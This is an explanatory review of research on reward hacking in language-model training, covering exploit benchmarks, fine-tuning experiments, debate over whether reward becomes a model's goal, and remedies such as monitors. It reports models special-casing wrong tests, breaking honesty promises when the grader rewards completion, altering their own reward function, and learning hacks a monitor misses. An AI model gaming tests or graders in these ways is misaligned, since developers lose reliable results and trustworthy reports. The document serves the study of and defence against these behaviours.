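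Its test for individual responses is more widely useful. A response is a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists but fails once the loophole is gone. When the loophole was a hint, the researchers supplied a wrong hint and checked whether the model failed, which is a stricter test than leaving the hint out.

A model trained without the loophole can also serve as the reference for judging a remedy. *Steering RL Training* counts a remedy as successful only if it brings hacking down to that model's rate or below without performing worse on the task. The second condition matters because a remedy could reduce hacking just by making the model less capable.

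### Exploits that models learned slowly

A hack that earns more reward will not necessarily spread. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each paired with a grader it can fool. Some exploits need only a particular string in a comment, while others require the program to alter the inputs the grader uses to compute the right answers. A model can in principle work out the exploit from hints in the problem descriptions. A separate, secure grader shows how much of a model's reward is undeserved.

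EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs gave the model feedback on a first attempt. Unless the prompt asked for exploits, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstates the hacking, because weak tests also passed some programs that had bugs but no exploits.

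On problems where an honest attempt fails and an exploit passes, the exploit gets more reward. The models' mostly honest behaviour was therefore what the developers wanted, but it did not maximize reward. Exploration failure is a plausible explanation, because when models rarely hack at the start of training, there are few hacks to reinforce.

EleutherAI suspects a related cause, that Qwen 3 models do not transfer a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. It fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find them, each finding about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Counting the exploits among sampled responses early in training would help show whether the slow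 learning came from rare attempts to exploit or from poor transfer between problems.

### More hacking after training on honest answers

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tests a case where the training signal never favours hacking. The prompt for each coding problem included test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one. A system prompt told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and 28% of the model's responses were hacks.

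The experimenters sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks with the help of a model judge and manual checks, leaving 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems from the same source, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When they kept the instruction during fine-tuning, hacking decreased.

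The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on filtered responses, but the filter works like a reward of 1 for honest programs and 0 for hacks. The filter checked only the final program, while training also reinforced the reasoning. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. For a problem about finding the largest of three numbers, the model planned in its reasoning to return the first number in some cases to satisfy the tests, but its program correctly returned the largest.

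A model that matched these examples perfectly would think about tests more often but still never hack. The extra hacking is therefore a suboptimal heuristic even under the fine-tuning loss, which includes the reasoning. One commentator suggests that fine-tuning changed the model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, and that the model then hacked because it tends to act consistently with its reasoning.

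Fine-tuning on the same 146 responses also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It decreased hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, though less than fine-tuning that kept the instruction did. Because the responses affected models that had not written them, the effect can't depend entirely on hidden signals that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up.

The experimenters also report that these honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary fine-tuning on hacks alone. Another commentator pointed out that the ordinary fine-tuning kept the instruction to hack, so it may have taught the model to hack only when told, which makes the comparison less striking. Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a better test of the explanation. The experimenters had not tried this, and they think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

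### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Alex Turner, who suggested the idea behind that experiment, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a model's habits and need not become what the model pursues. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations produced that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Training strengthens computations about reward only if they were already helping to produce the action.

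Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy do not contradict this, because they assume far more exploration than real training involves. Under those assumptions, an agent would inevitably cross the world for a highly rewarding drug, but a real agent that never tries the drug never has a craving for it reinforced.

Turner argues that training selects equally for high reward and for anything that always accompanies it. This responds to the objection that training selects for models that earn a lot of reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects just as much as seeking reward. The amount of reward the agent earns therefore can't show which motive it has.

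Turner's claim is about a strict kind of reward optimiser, one that would rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. A model that hardcodes test answers need not be one, since it may only be trying to make the tests pass. In December 2025, Turner defended the original argument on these grounds and cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner also considered reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about reward early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts.

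A commentator distinguishes the claim that training reinforces a model's written reasoning from the broader theory's claim that it reinforces the internal computation that produced a response. The perfect-labels experiment supports the first claim more directly, because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that change could involve a different computation.

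*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues instead that a policy maximises the reward it receives, and that the problem is the mismatch between this reward and the one the developers want. This describes the direction of training pressure well, but EleutherAI's results show that a policy can remain well short of the maximum. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a motivation's influence after training depends on both how well training rewards the resulting behaviour and how likely the motivation was to begin with. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible on the second count too, because it is a simple goal that leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning.

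### Models that follow their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition than Turner's. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike and receive the same reward.

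To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. They did this with an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

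| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also generally sided with the grader more often as training progressed, although the trend varied between evaluations. Their choices between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little.

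Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to hack had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards what the grader supposedly rewarded from 33 to 86 percentage points. We would expect this if hacks that earn reward also reinforce attention to the grader.

The increase may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The models and their training differed in many ways, so comparing the two results does not show what makes reward-seeking increase.

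### What varied training favours

The variety of training tasks may affect whether a model learns to seek reward. Turner's 2022 essay noted that many different tasks might all reinforce thoughts about reward, while each would reinforce its own specialised habits only occasionally. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to prevail over specialised habits.

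A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the model uses 5% of the time at first. The model also has a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which it uses one time in a million at first. Both earn 0.35 more reward than honest attempts. Training lasts 40 units, divided equally between the environments. Training in an environment reinforces that environment's trick and the general strategy, but not the other tricks.

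| Environments | Honest attempts | Local trick | General strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 51% |

The calculation leaves out chance, which could prevent a model from ever sampling such a rare strategy. It also treats reward-seeking as a fully general skill. A commentator on *Physics of RL* observes that arithmetic is useful across environments too, so varied training strengthens useful general skills as well as undesirable strategies.

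Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, provides a way to measure such pressures. Its Trait Selection Decomposition is a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during training. The researchers checked it in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. They argue that remedies can address the root cause of misaligned traits only if developers know which pressures make those traits more common. Measuring the pressures would let people test explanations they have so far argued about mostly in qualitative terms.

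### Choosing a remedy

If the unwanted behaviour earns more reward, the first remedy is to repair the reward by correcting tests, adding hidden ones or closing loopholes. Developers can also add a monitor that penalises suspicious responses. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues that the monitor then becomes part of the reward, and the model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine the updates from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This can prevent even hacks that the monitor doesn't detect, though they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

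If both behaviours earn the same reward, developers can vary the tasks so that the unwanted one starts to fail. This should work against a trick that depends on one test format, but it is less promising against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly infers what each new grader rewards will still score well. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues argue that a wider range of training tasks is not enough. Further training might correct the model's mistakes about the grader without changing the model's reliance on the grader.

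If the unwanted behaviour earns less, the reward already favours the intended one, so the remedy has to change what the model tries or what training reinforces along with it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* argues that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward is ever applied to. Demonstrations or prompts can make a rare strategy common enough to reinforce. The starting model matters for the same reason, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how behaviours that are already common can become even more common.

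Azarbal and colleagues have also adapted the set-up of the perfect-labels experiment to reduce misbehaviour. They generate responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then reinforce those responses under more tolerant prompts. The aim is for the model to keep behaving well without a prompt that discourages misbehaviour.

The order of these changes matters. In an environment like EleutherAI's, encouraging exploration before closing the loopholes would help the model find hacks that earn more reward. After closing the loopholes, developers should check that the model still makes honest attempts often enough for the new reward to strengthen them.
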